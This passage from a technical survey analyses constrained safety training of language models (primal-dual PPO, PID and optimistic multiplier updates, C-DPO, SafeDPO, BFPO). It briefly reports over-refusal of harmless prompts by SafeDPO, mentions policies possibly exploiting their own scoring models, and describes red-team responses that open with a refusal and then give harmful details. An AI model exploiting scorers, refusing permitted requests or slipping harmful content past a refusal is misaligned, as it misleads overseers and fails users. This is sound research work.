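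Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single run, the figure alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, although the training curves looked stable when averaged over several random seeds. Saving many checkpoints and choosing the best would not necessarily help, because agents that oscillate like this seldom satisfy the constraint and earn a high reward at the same time.

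### How the KL penalty helps

Without a KL penalty, the best policy for a fixed λ can jump from one extreme to another. In the three-response example with β = 0, harmful compliance has the highest combined score whenever λ is below 0.5, and cautious help has the highest score just above 0.5. A small change in λ across 0.5 moves the cost from +3 to −1. The best policy for a budget of zero is a mixture of 75% cautious help and 25% harmful compliance, but at λ = 0.5 every mixture of the two scores equally well, so training on r − 0.5c does not favor the right mixture. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right fixed weights are enough.

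The KL penalty removes this problem because the tilted policy is unique and changes smoothly with λ. For a single prompt, the policy's expected cost falls at a rate of Var(c)/β as λ rises, where Var(c) is the variance of the cost under that policy. Near the solution of the example with β = 1, raising λ by 0.1 lowers the expected cost by about 0.36. Halving β would make the expected cost fall faster as λ rises, so weak KL penalties require smaller multiplier steps.

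In the two-number game, a KL penalty pulls x back towards zero with strength μ: x_new = x − η(y + μx). For moderate μ, each simultaneous step multiplies the size of the swing by √(1 − ημ + η²), on average over a turn. The swing shrinks if μ is greater than η and grows if μ is less than η. A KL penalty can therefore make plain primal-dual updates converge if the steps are small enough.

This qualifies the claim in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that plain updates may fail in constrained RLHF even when a KL penalty makes the policy's problem strongly concave. The paper supports this claim with a game like xy, which has no such penalty and so cannot establish it. Plain methods do lack a guarantee that covers practical step sizes.

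### Delay and noise in language-model training

Each extra step of delay in the cost measurement adds about η²/2 to the oscillation's per-step growth rate, or 0.5% at η = 0.1. Language-model training has several sources of delay.

The moving average of the cost is one source of delay. With a four-batch window, the costs being averaged are on average one and a half batches old. A shorter window reduces the delay but leaves more noise. If individual costs have a standard deviation of 5, the mean of 64 responses has a standard error of about 0.6, and λ changes in response to that error as if the policy had changed. In a system with little damping, this noise can sustain an oscillation that would otherwise die out.

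Inexact policy steps add further delay because they move the policy only gradually towards the tilted policy for a new λ. Stooke and colleagues observe that these steps can also make a multiplier drift away from its correct value even if it starts there. Convergence proofs often deal with this by making λ change more slowly than the policy, but cost then stays above its limit for a long time before the penalty takes full effect.

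The log-space rule in Safe RLHF reacts slowly when λ is low, which adds more delay after a long safe period. At a learning rate of 0.04, the higher of Dai and colleagues' two, an average cost 5 above the budget raises λ by 22% in one update when λ is 1, but by only 2% when λ is 0.1. If the cost stayed at that level, λ would need about 46 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, while a rule that added α · J_C directly to λ would need five.

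### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers know the problem from control systems such as thermostats. The ordinary multiplier update is *integral* control, in which the correction depends on the sum of past errors. Stooke and colleagues add two terms to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = K_P · J_C + K_I · (sum of past J_C) + K_D · (latest change in J_C),

with negative results reset to zero. J_C is again the expected cost minus the budget, and the three constants, called gains, set the strength of each term. The proportional term lowers λ as soon as the cost begins to fall, without waiting for it to reach the budget. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is climbing, even if it is still within the budget.

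Stooke and colleagues explain the effect by treating training as continuous motion. With integral control alone, the policy's parameters θ obey

θ̈ + Aθ̇ + α g ∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

Here f is the quantity to minimise, g is the excess cost, and the dots denote rates of change over training. This is the equation of an oscillator, with A as the friction. An older result guarantees convergence to a point satisfying the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction. In the xy game A is zero, so nothing slows the motion, but a KL penalty can add friction through f. The proportional term adds K_P · ∇g∇gᵀ to A. This matrix resists only movements that change the cost, and it never makes the friction negative.

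Stooke and colleagues analyze an equality constraint with exact gradients, and leave the theory of choosing the gains to later work. They also warn that the derivative term may itself be prone to instability. In language-model training, that term would depend on the difference between two noisy averages, so a controller with only the proportional and integral terms seems a more sensible starting point.

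In the robot task described above, PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations. *Saute RL* (2022) compares PID with ordinary multiplier updates on other simulated control tasks and finds no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car has to reach a goal, PID had a lower average cost (13.72 against 16.65) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). These figures cover costs over all episodes and don't measure oscillation directly. Still, PID doesn't improve safety on every task, and neither paper tests it on language models.

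### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods replace the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1), which extrapolates the latest change one step ahead. For the multiplier, this is closely related to PID control, because the expression equals g_t + (g_t − g_(t−1)), and summing it over training gives an integral term and a proportional term with equal gains. For the policy, leaving the KL penalty aside, the extrapolation turns the combined score r − λc into r − (2λ_t − λ_(t−1))c. If λ is rising, the policy trains against a multiplier slightly higher than the current one.

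The table shows what this does to the xy game with η = 0.1. Each figure is the factor by which one step multiplies the size of the swing:

| Update rule | Order | Factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Simultaneous | 1.005 |
| Plain | Policy first, then multiplier | 1.000 |
| Optimistic multiplier, plain policy | Simultaneous | 1.000 |
| Optimistic multiplier, plain policy | Policy first, then multiplier | 0.995 |
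| Both optimistic | Simultaneous | 0.995 |

Moskovitz and colleagues prove a general version of the third row: for some convex-concave problems, no combination of one optimistic and one ordinary player converges. They had hoped to modify only the multiplier and leave the reinforcement learning algorithm alone, but this result rules that out as a general solution. Their proof concerns simultaneous updates, but in the fourth row, where λ is updated using the new policy, optimism in the multiplier alone is enough for convergence in this game.

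ReLOAD has a last-iterate guarantee when both players use optimistic updates, provided that a solution exists, the gradients change at a bounded rate L, and the step size stays below 1/(2L). The analysis also represents the policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action, which makes the problem linear in the policy and in the multiplier. The problem loses this structure when the policy is expressed through network weights. A geometric rate, in which the error falls by at least a constant factor per step, needs an additional curvature condition that a purely linear problem does not meet. The experiments cover small discrete problems and simulated control tasks.

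The KL penalty supplies some of the missing curvature, and the February 2026 paper *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* uses it to prove a geometric rate for constrained RLHF. Each iteration of its method first computes a provisional policy from the previous multiplier and a provisional multiplier from the previous provisional policy. It then makes the actual updates, using the provisional multiplier for the policy and the provisional policy for the multiplier. The theorem bounds the distance to the optimum after t iterations:

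KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ‖λ* − λ_t‖² ≤ C · ρ^(t−1), with ρ < 1,

where π* and λ* are the optimal policy and multiplier. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores, exact expectations and steps of a suitable size. The reference policy must also give every response at least some minimum probability p_min, and the optimisation must range over all possible policies.

For a policy with shared weights, the paper proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. This result also requires that some policy the network can represent is strictly within the budget, that log-probabilities change at a bounded rate with the weights, and that errors in each policy update are small. The bound on the remaining error contains 2/(1 − ρ), which is 200 if ρ = 0.99, multiplied by a term that depends on the update errors and p_min. For responses of several hundred tokens, p_min is extremely small, so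 the bound is probably of little numerical use for a real language model.

The paper illustrates the method with two responses. The first has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.3. The budget is zero, so the policy may choose the first response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already chooses it exactly 30% of the time, so the reference policy is the optimum, with λ = 1. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both variables, the optimistic method converges and the plain method diverges.

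The failure seems to depend on the settings. Suppose the plain method uses the same kind of policy step as the optimistic one. Simultaneous updates then enlarge the swing by about 2% per step near the optimum, which fits the reported divergence. But if each λ update uses the new policy, the swing shrinks by about 1.5% per step. Simultaneous updates would also converge if the multiplier's step were below about 0.24. The main text does not give the order of the baseline's updates. The example shows that optimistic updates remain stable at larger steps, but not that plain updates fail in general.

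The language-model experiment departs further from the theorem because the researchers used ordinary PPO for the policy and describe the optimistic correction only for log λ. The tested method is therefore a proportional-integral controller in log space, so the experiment supports Stooke and colleagues' approach as much as it supports the full optimistic method.

### A fixed penalty in place of a learned multiplier

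*Certifiable Safe RLHF* does away with the multiplier update. It maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · max( E[ c(x, y) ] − b, 0 ),

together with the usual KL penalty, for a constant λ. Unlike fixed weighting on r − νc, this objective gives no credit for reducing the cost below the budget. With no running total of past costs, λ cannot cause the slow cycle.

In theory this also makes tuning easier, because λ only has to be high enough. For the constrained problem over all policies, any λ larger than the correct multiplier gives the same optimum as the original problem. In the three-response example with β = 1, penalties of 1, 20 and 100 would all lead to the policy with an expected cost of zero, because each exceeds the correct multiplier of 0.51.

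The paper's own theorem is weaker. If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the optimal policy exceeds the budget by at most ε. The proof also assumes, without listing it as a condition, that the best policy within the budget has a non-negative expected reward. Doubling the required λ makes that assumption unnecessary. The theorem leaves out the KL penalty and applies to the exact optimum, which training may not reach.

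The bound is too loose to be much use at the published setting of λ = 20. The cost model outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1, and if rewards reach 10, the theorem allows the average cost to exceed its limit by 0.5, half of that range. The researchers acknowledge that they use a moderate λ without reference to R_max. The guarantee also applies only to the average cost over prompts and responses, not to individual answers.

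The method also still requires tuning in practice. The researchers chose λ after trying several values and describe the choice as task-dependent. With λ between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat safety training, remained unsafe. With λ = 30, every response fell in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. The lower range was for a multiplier that varied during training, so the two settings differ in more than size. If any sufficiently high penalty gave the same policy, a value of 30 shouldn't have reduced helpfulness like this.

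Noise in the cost estimates can explain part of the difference. Training estimates the cost separately for each small batch and applies the penalty only if that estimate is over the budget, so a policy exactly at the budget would trigger the penalty in about half of all batches. Training settles roughly where the penalty weight λ times the share of penalised batches equals the correct multiplier. If that multiplier is 0.5 and λ is 20, then only 2.5% of batches should trigger the penalty, which requires an average cost about two standard errors below the budget. A higher λ or noisier batches push the policy further below the budget. So λ still affects how cautious the policy is, and the method replaces a slow cycle with abrupt switching, in which the weight on cost jumps between 0 and λ.

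The budget also has to be chosen, and the paper's notation for it is unclear. The paper lists thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, which probably follow Safe RLHF's opposite sign convention and mean budgets of 0.4 and 0.5. Under the paper's own formula, the negative values would put every possible cost over the limit, so the penalty would always be on and the method would be ordinary fixed weighting.

### Measured and asserted instability in language models

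Most good evidence of oscillation comes from simulated control. For language models, the evidence consists of a few training curves and many general statements. Dai and colleagues plotted λ and the averaged cost for their first round to show that λ fell once the model met the budget, but one curve can't show how much the result varies between runs. The Safe RLHF-V experiments on image questions provide more direct evidence, with an oscillating λ and occasional collapses.

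The optimistic primal-dual experiment includes training curves for Alpaca-7B with the released Safe RLHF reward and cost models. The plain method ended with worse safety, while the optimistic method met the constraint and kept a competitive reward. But the researchers deliberately chose large steps to make the plain method unstable. Compared with Dai and colleagues, they used learning rates about five times as high for the policy and ten times as high for the critics, and a step for log λ of 0.5 instead of 0.01 to 0.04. The main text reports no variation across seeds, and the evaluation uses the same two scoring models as the training.

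*Certifiable Safe RLHF* lists unstable training among the main faults of Lagrangian methods, but it supports this with citations and its models' final scores, not with curves of λ or cost. With the cost model held fixed, its penalty method produced more safe responses than the Lagrangian method. But that difference could come from a stricter effective budget, and it doesn't show that either run oscillated.

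It is therefore still unclear how often primal-dual PPO oscillates at commonly used step sizes. Finding out would require repeated runs at those step sizes, with λ and cost plotted separately for each seed, because averaging over seeds can hide oscillations.

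## Constrained variants of direct preference optimization

DPO avoids the sampling that makes primal-dual PPO expensive, so several groups have tried to add a safety constraint to it.

### Why preference pairs cannot express a budget

Harmlessness pairs show which of two responses is safer but not where zero cost lies, so DPO on these pairs alone cannot enforce a budget. For a given multiplier λ, DPO would also need pairs ranked by r − λc, but annotators rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. If one response is both more helpful and less harmful, it has the higher combined score for every λ. Otherwise, the order depends on the size of the differences in reward and cost. In the three-response example, harmful compliance and cautious help change places at λ = 0.5, which cannot be determined from the two rankings alone.

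### Constrained DPO

Liu and colleagues solve both problems by bringing back the reward and cost models. Their method, Constrained DPO or C-DPO, starts from 15,000 pairs in BeaverTails. The two models score every stored response once, and training then repeats four steps:

1. Compute r − λc for both responses in each pair, and label the one with the higher value as preferred.
2. Run DPO on the relabelled pairs.
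3. Sample four responses from the trained policy to each of 1,000 prompts, and average their costs.
4. Subtract the budget from this average, multiply by a learning rate α, and add the result to λ.

The published run used a budget of zero, a starting λ of 0.5, α = 0.04 and 15 rounds. Each round trains the policy for the current λ before changing λ again, which removes most of the lag that causes oscillations in primal-dual PPO. After the last round, the algorithm keeps the policy with the highest average reward among those that met the budget. In the published training curve, λ settled near 0.4, and Liu and colleagues took their best policy from around the eighth or ninth round.

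Liu and colleagues' proof that step 2 finds the tilted policy requires random labels. The higher-scoring response should win with the Bradley-Terry probability for r − λc, so nearly equal scores should split the labels almost evenly. To save computation, they always label the higher-scoring response as preferred. In the three-response example with λ = 0.51, cautious help scores 2.51 and harmful compliance 2.47, so cautious help would win only 51% of the time with random labels. With fixed labels it wins every time, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy shifts further from harmful compliance towards cautious help. At the exact optimum, harmful compliance would have zero probability whatever the value of β. Just below λ = 0.5, cautious help would have zero probability instead.

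The shortcut can thus bring back the sudden jumps that the KL penalty is supposed to remove. These jumps matter less with 15,000 pairs, because different pairs change order at different values of λ, and a DPO run stops long before any gap becomes infinite. One remedy would be to include both orders of each pair in the loss, weighted by their Bradley-Terry probabilities, which needs no new samples because the scores are already available.

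Liu and colleagues evaluated the models on 2,000 test prompts, with five responses to each. The table gives means and standard deviations:

| Model | Base model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | Llama-2-7B | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO on reward alone | Llama-2-7B | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (primal-dual PPO) | Alpaca-7B | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
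| C-DPO, λ = 1 | Llama-2-7B | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | Llama-2-7B | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

The results for the Llama-2 models match the theory. Training on reward alone raises the cost, and a higher λ lowers both cost and reward. C-DPO with λ = 0.4 meets the cost budget of zero and keeps most of the reward that plain DPO gained.

The comparison with Beaver-v1 is weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that C-DPO earns a much higher reward under the same constraint, but Beaver-v1's cost ended far below the budget, so it gave up more reward than the constraint required. C-DPO with λ = 1 is a closer match in cost, and its reward is still 2.5 points higher. But Beaver-v1 started from Alpaca-7B, while C-DPO started from a Llama-2-7B model that Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned on the whole BeaverTails dataset. Without scores for Alpaca-7B, the table can't show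 how much each method improved its starting model. The models that labelled C-DPO's training pairs also scored the results, so the evaluation would miss any errors in those models that C-DPO had learned to exploit.

Many responses can be harmful even when the average cost is −0.58, because the standard deviations are large. If the costs followed a normal distribution, about 49% of the responses at λ = 0.4 would have a positive cost and so count as harmful, compared with about 22% at λ = 1. The real distribution may have a different shape, but Liu and colleagues confirm that the λ = 0.4 model gives more harmful responses. When they asked how to smuggle goods across a border, the λ = 0.4 model began with how to find and scout a route, while the λ = 1 model discussed licences and customs clearance.

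The table also suggests that the trained policies are far from the tilted policies. Between λ = 0.4 and λ = 1, the average cost fell by 8.9, or about 15 per unit of λ. For tilted policies, this rate equals the variance of the cost within a prompt divided by β. With β = 0.1, a rate of 15 implies a standard deviation of only 1.2 within a prompt, while the overall standard deviations are between 12 and 17. Unless nearly all of that variation is between prompts, the trained policies respond to λ much less than the theory predicts. This may be why the multiplier was so stable. At a rate of 15, each update with α = 0.04 corrects about 60% of the excess cost. If the policies had followed the theory with a standard deviation of 5 within each prompt, the first update would have overshot, with a correction ten times the excess cost.

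### Primal-dual DPO without reward and cost models

C-DPO still depends on a reward model and a cost model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, derive a loss that uses the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs directly. They start from the formula for the tilted policy and solve it for the cost:

c(x, y) = (1/λ) · ( r(x, y) − β log( π_λ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − β log Z_λ(x) ).

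The reward in this expression is unknown, but ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs yields a policy π_r that contains the same information. The difference in reward between two responses equals β times the difference in their values of log(π_r / π_ref). Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula for the harmlessness pairs removes Z_λ, and π_ref cancels as well. With y_s as the safer response and y_h as the more harmful one, the loss becomes

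L = −E[ log σ( (β/λ) · ( log( π(y_s | x) / π_r(y_s | x) ) − log( π(y_h | x) / π_r(y_h | x) ) ) ) ].

This is the ordinary DPO loss on harmlessness pairs, with π_r as the reference policy and β/λ as the KL strength. A higher λ keeps the final policy less close to the helpful policy π_r, so the harmlessness pairs can change it more. The procedure trains two language models, π_r and the final policy, while Safe RLHF and C-DPO each train a reward model, a cost model and a policy.

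The harmlessness pairs don't determine the zero point of the cost, so updating λ requires another kind of data. In the theoretical algorithm, several annotators independently judge each fresh response from the current policy as safe or unsafe. The probability of an "unsafe" verdict is σ(c), so the inverse of σ converts the share of unsafe verdicts into a cost. For example, if 4 of 20 annotators call a response unsafe, the estimated cost is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. This method needs a great many labels, because even 20 annotators would all call a response with a true cost of −3 safe about 38% of the time, which would give an estimate of minus infinity.

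The algorithm then raises or lowers λ in proportion to the estimated excess cost and keeps it between 0 and 2ρ. The constant ρ is an upper bound on the correct multiplier, calculated from a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. It equals the best policy's objective minus this policy's objective, divided by the budget minus this policy's cost. In the three-response example, the policy of always refusing gives ρ ≈ 1.5, which is above the correct multiplier of 0.51. Nobody knows these quantities for a language model, so Du and colleagues tune ρ by experiment.

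### What the convergence theorem assumes about the data

Du and colleagues bound the loss in the objective and the amount by which the policy exceeds the budget. These bounds are average-iterate results. They apply to a policy drawn at random from all the training rounds and don't show that the last policy converges. The errors shrink with more rounds and more safety labels, but only if the stored pairs have enough coverage.

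Coverage here means how precisely the stored comparisons determine a response's score. The bound averages this precision over the responses of the optimal policy and of every policy produced during training, separately for the helpfulness and harmlessness data. The theorem assumes that every cost lies between −C_max and C_max. A response that appears in no harmlessness pair adds at least C_max times its probability to the bound on excess cost, so the bound in effect treats its cost as unknown.

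The theory is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every prompt-response pair separately and ignores similarities between them. A real network can learn from one recipe for explosives that a slightly different recipe is also harmful. The theorem is still useful for showing that the data must cover the responses the trained policies will write, although nobody knows those responses when collecting the data. The bound is useless as a numerical guarantee for language because it grows with the number of possible prompt-response pairs.

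Du and colleagues also analyse an online version that collects new preferences during training. It subtracts a bonus from the log-ratio of responses that the data covers poorly, so training has to raise their probability further to reach the same loss. The policy produces more of these responses, which annotators can then compare. This removes the coverage terms from the bound, but the number of rounds must still be large compared with the number of possible prompt-response pairs. Du and colleagues do not test this version in their language-model experiments.

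The experiments test two simpler versions. One keeps λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it has no budget. The other starts from the λ = 2 model and adapts λ for 20 training steps, using a cost model released by the Safe RLHF project. This adaptation takes less than an hour on four GPUs, but it again requires the cost model that the derivation had removed.

The fixed version still worked surprisingly well with little helpfulness data. With λ = 3, using only 1% of the roughly 27,000 helpfulness pairs lowered the average reward from 0.14 to −0.69 but improved the average cost from −10.60 to −12.12.

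The results for the adaptive version are harder to interpret. Raising the budget from 1.495 to 1.5 increased the average reward from −9.96 to −4.26, far more than such a small change should. At the chosen budget of 1.495, the average cost was 3.05, and the adaptive model did worse than the fixed λ = 3 model on both reward and cost. Du and colleagues nevertheless present the adaptive version as better, so one set of figures may be wrong or mislabelled.

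In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) replace the cost model with a constraint on a safety loss. Their data contains preference pairs for reward and a safe or unsafe label for each segment of behaviour. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of safe segments relative to the reference policy and lowers that of unsafe ones, and they impose the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. The constraint therefore applies to how well the policy separates safe from unsafe segments in the stored data, not to the expected cost of its new behaviour. Gong et al. developed the method for continuous control tasks, where errors in learned rewards and costs accumulate over many steps, and did not test it on language models.

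### SafeDPO and Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization

Some methods have no multiplier at all. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, and Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO), use only a helpfulness ranking and a safe or unsafe label for each response. The table shows how they treat the four possible kinds of pair:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | SafeDPO | BFPO label |
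|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps the order | +0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | Keeps the order, adds a margin | +1 |
| Harmful | Safe | Reverses the order, adds a margin | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | Discards the pair | −0.5 |

SafeDPO keeps the KL-penalised objective but requires c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response the policy can produce, the stricter rule that Dai and colleagues first wrote down and then relaxed. The exact solution is the tilted policy for λ = 0 with all harmful responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In the three-response example, this policy would refuse 12% of the time and give cautious help 88% of the time. Its expected reward is 1.76, compared with 2.30 under an average budget of zero, which allowed harmful compliance 28% of the time. Kim and colleagues assume that the reference policy gives safe responses at least some minimum probability for every prompt.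 A model that can refuse should satisfy this assumption.

After sorting the pairs, SafeDPO runs ordinary DPO, except that when a pair contains a safe and a harmful response, training must separate them by an extra margin Δ to reach the same loss. *BSO* (2026) calls this margin a heuristic that does not follow from the objective, and Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the optimum unchanged. These claims are compatible because a harmful response has zero probability at the optimum, so its distance from a safe one is already infinite and a finite margin makes no difference. The margin does affect the course of training. Values from 0 to 20 all gave a high proportion of safe responses, while Δ = 50 reduced helpfulness.

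Reversing the pairs is the important step, because leaving out bad examples evidently doesn't teach the model to avoid them. Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with a DPO model trained only on pairs whose preferred response was safe. On the 200 harmful prompts of XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals, that model gave safe responses 26.5% of the time, compared with 100% for SafeDPO.

But SafeDPO also fully or partly refused 12.4% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. The other safety-trained models in the comparison refused 1% to 4%. On 100 questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, human annotators scored SafeDPO 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, compared with 0.43 and 0.868 for the fine-tuned model it started from. GPT-4, however, rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all the models. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 counts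 safety as part of helpfulness.

BFPO has no explicit constraint. Its labels set a target for how far training should separate the two responses:

L_BFPO = E[ ( log( π(y_1 | x) / π_ref(y_1 | x) ) − log( π(y_2 | x) / π_ref(y_2 | x) ) − g/τ )² ],

where y_1 is the more helpful response, y_2 the less helpful one, g the label from the table, and τ a constant that plays the role of β. The general formula for the label is 1.5 · s_1 − 0.5 · s_2 − α, where s is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, and α = 0.5 in the main experiments. (This α is unrelated to the learning rate for λ.)

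Zhang and colleagues prove that for α = 0 this loss has the same optimum as KL-penalised training on the reward (s + E_s)(p + ½). Here p is the probability that the response is more helpful than another response from the policy, and E_s is the share of the policy's responses to the prompt that are safe. This reward can be higher for a harmful response than for a safe one. If E_s = 0.9, a harmful response with p = 0.9 scores 1.26, while a safe refusal with p = 0.1 scores 1.14.

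Setting α = 0.5 corrects this. If the safety of the other response does not depend on which of the two is more helpful, averaging a response's labels over all the responses it could be paired with gives a safe response a score of ½ + E_s · p and a harmful one a score of −(1 − E_s) · p, up to a shared constant. Every safe response then ranks above every harmful one, and the most helpful harmful response ranks last, as Zhang and colleagues intended. However, the independence assumption is questionable because the method exists to handle conflicts between helpfulness and safety.

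In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs from separate datasets. When prompted for harmful content, the BFPO model gave harmless responses 95.24% of the time, compared with 39.71% for a DPO model trained on a simple mixture of the two datasets. But much of the gain seems to come from the squared loss. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss and a constant label, already reached 89.76%. BFPO without its shift α or its balanced batches of safety and helpfulness data reached 88.76%, although it was more helpful than IPO (15.59 against 13.15 on AlpacaEval). BFPO's labels seem to preserve helpfulness, while the balanced batches account for a good part of the extra safety.

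### What a method loses without a budget

With a budget, a developer can set a stricter limit for a children's tutor than for a tool used by security researchers, and then check whether the trained model meets it. SafeDPO and BFPO have no such setting. SafeDPO's limit depends on how the annotators separated safe responses from unsafe ones, so changing it means relabelling the data. In BFPO, the balance depends on the constants in the label and on the mixture of data. A developer can adjust these and measure the resulting harm, but must find suitable values by trial and error, as with fixed weighting.

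Binary labels also discard the degree of harm. SafeDPO treats a mildly rude answer and instructions for a weapon as equally unacceptable, and a single label can change a borderline response from acceptable to forbidden. A learned cost model can weigh these cases differently if it is accurate.

The loss is smaller than it first appears because a budget on the average cost is a poor match for what most developers want. C-DPO met its budget while probably giving harmful responses to a large share of the test prompts, and SafeDPO has no setting meant to produce that outcome. A rule that applies to every response is easier to explain to users and closer to how people judge a single dangerous answer. But under such a rule, any uncertainty about whether a response is safe leads to refusals, and the developer can't accept a little more risk to reduce them.

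In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue that a single safety score can leave a model safe on average but relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. They formulate a separate constraint for each category, with its own adaptive margin.

### The limits of fixed data

All of these methods train on previously collected responses, but the trained policy generates its own. Suppose that the three-response example has a fourth possible response, which opens with a refusal and then supplies the harmful details, at a cost of 3. If no stored pair contains this response, the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the other three. If those three have an average cost of zero and their relative probabilities stay fixed, raising the fourth response's probability from zero to 20% raises the expected cost from zero to 0.6 without changing the loss. Beaver-v1 produced mixed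 answers of this kind in red-teaming.

DPO can widen the gap between a preferred and a rejected response while making both less likely, so some probability must move to responses outside the pair. The loss doesn't constrain where this probability goes, so the model's shared weights determine which responses gain it. Many of these will be harmless variations on the preferred response, but others may be new kinds of harmful answer. SafeDPO and BFPO would not detect them during training because they never sample from the policy.

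C-DPO samples responses and uses the cost model to estimate their average cost. If the cost is too high, C-DPO can only raise λ, which reorders the stored pairs in favour of safer responses. When the excess cost comes from a kind of response that no pair contains, this helps only as far as the network generalises to it from the stored examples. Primal-dual PPO instead scores the harmful responses that the policy samples and lowers their probability directly. Both methods depend on the cost model scoring unfamiliar text accurately.

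SafeDPO widens the gap by discarding every pair with two harmful responses, since these pairs probably come most often from the prompts that are best at provoking harm. Training too long on the remaining pairs is another risk. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report severe overfitting in safety alignment and attribute it to an imbalance in how well the model comprehends the two responses in a pair.

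The obvious remedy is to collect pairs from the model to be trained. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Zephyr-7B, a chat model already trained with DPO for helpfulness. They had it answer 9,000 harmful prompts twice, kept the roughly 1,500 prompts that led to harmful responses, and used models to label safety and rank helpfulness. Further training on this data raised the share of harmless responses from 62.94% to 74.39% with DPO and to 88.79% with BFPO, with no loss of helpfulness and no human annotation. However, the new pairs come from the old policy, so the data would need to be collected again after a large change in the policy.

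## Computing the multiplier before training

Primal-dual PPO and Constrained DPO both have to train a policy to find the multiplier. But the tilted policy has an explicit formula, so a developer can estimate its expected cost at any λ from responses already sampled from the reference policy, without training anything. Huang and colleagues use this estimate to compute λ first, then train the policy once on the fixed score r − λc.

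### The dual function in closed form

At the tilted policy, the Lagrangian for a single prompt reduces to β log Z_λ(x) + λb. Averaging over prompts gives the dual function:

g(λ) = β · E_x[ log Z_λ(x) ] + λb,

where Z_λ(x) is the average of exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ) over responses y from the reference policy. The trained policy no longer appears in the formula, and the only unknown is λ.

The slope of g shows where its minimum lies. Differentiating β log Z_λ(x) gives minus the ratio of two averages over reference responses: the average of c · exp((r − λc)/β), divided by the average of exp((r − λc)/β). These exponential factors are the ones that turn the reference policy into the tilted policy, so the ratio is the tilted policy's expected cost. Averaged over prompts, the slope is

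g′(λ) = b − E[ c(x, y) ], with y drawn from π_λ.

Huang and colleagues use a safety score, which is the negative of the cost, so the slope is the tilted policy's expected safety score minus the required level.

Differentiating once more gives g″(λ) = E_x[ Var(c) ] / β, where Var(c) is the variance of the cost among the tilted policy's responses to one prompt. A variance is never negative, so g is convex and its slope never falls as λ rises. If the slope at λ = 0 is zero or positive, no penalty is needed. Otherwise, the right λ is where the slope reaches zero. Huang and colleagues prove that this λ is unique unless the safety score depends only on the prompt.

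Finding the zero of an increasing function is numerically easy. The search also avoids the lag that makes primal-dual PPO oscillate, because it evaluates each λ using the cost of the policy that is optimal for that λ.

### Solving the worked example

For the three-response example, with β = 1 and a budget of zero, the dual function is

g(λ) = log( 0.4 · e^(2λ) + 0.4 · e^(2 + λ) + 0.2 · e^(4 − 3λ) ).

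| λ | Refusal | Cautious help | Harmful compliance | Expected cost | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 21% | 76% | 2.03 | 2.66 |
| 0.25 | 7% | 39% | 54% | 1.08 | 2.26 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 58% | 29% | 0.03 | 2.13 |
| 0.51 | 13% | 59% | 28% | 0.00 | 2.13 |
| 0.75 | 19% | 68% | 13% | −0.69 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 26% | 70% | 5% | −1.07 | 2.45 |

Repeatedly halving the range finds λ quickly. The expected cost is above the budget at λ = 0 and below it at λ = 1. It is still slightly above the budget at 0.5 but below it at 0.75, so λ lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Ten halvings narrow the range to a width of about 0.001 and give λ ≈ 0.508.

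The policy there has an expected reward of 2.30 and a KL divergence of 0.17 from the reference policy. Its value in the constrained problem is therefore 2.30 − 0.17 = 2.13, which equals the minimum of g, as strong duality requires.

### MoCAN: one search, then one training run

For a language model, a sample of responses replaces the exact sum. Suppose the reference policy has written K responses to a prompt, with rewards r_i and costs c_i. The weight of response i is

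w_i = exp( (r_i − λc_i) / β ) / (the sum of the same expression over all K responses),

and the weighted average of the costs estimates the tilted policy's expected cost for that prompt. Averaging over prompts and subtracting from the budget gives the slope of g. The responses and scores don't depend on λ, β or the budget, so a developer can store them and solve for a new budget with almost no extra work.

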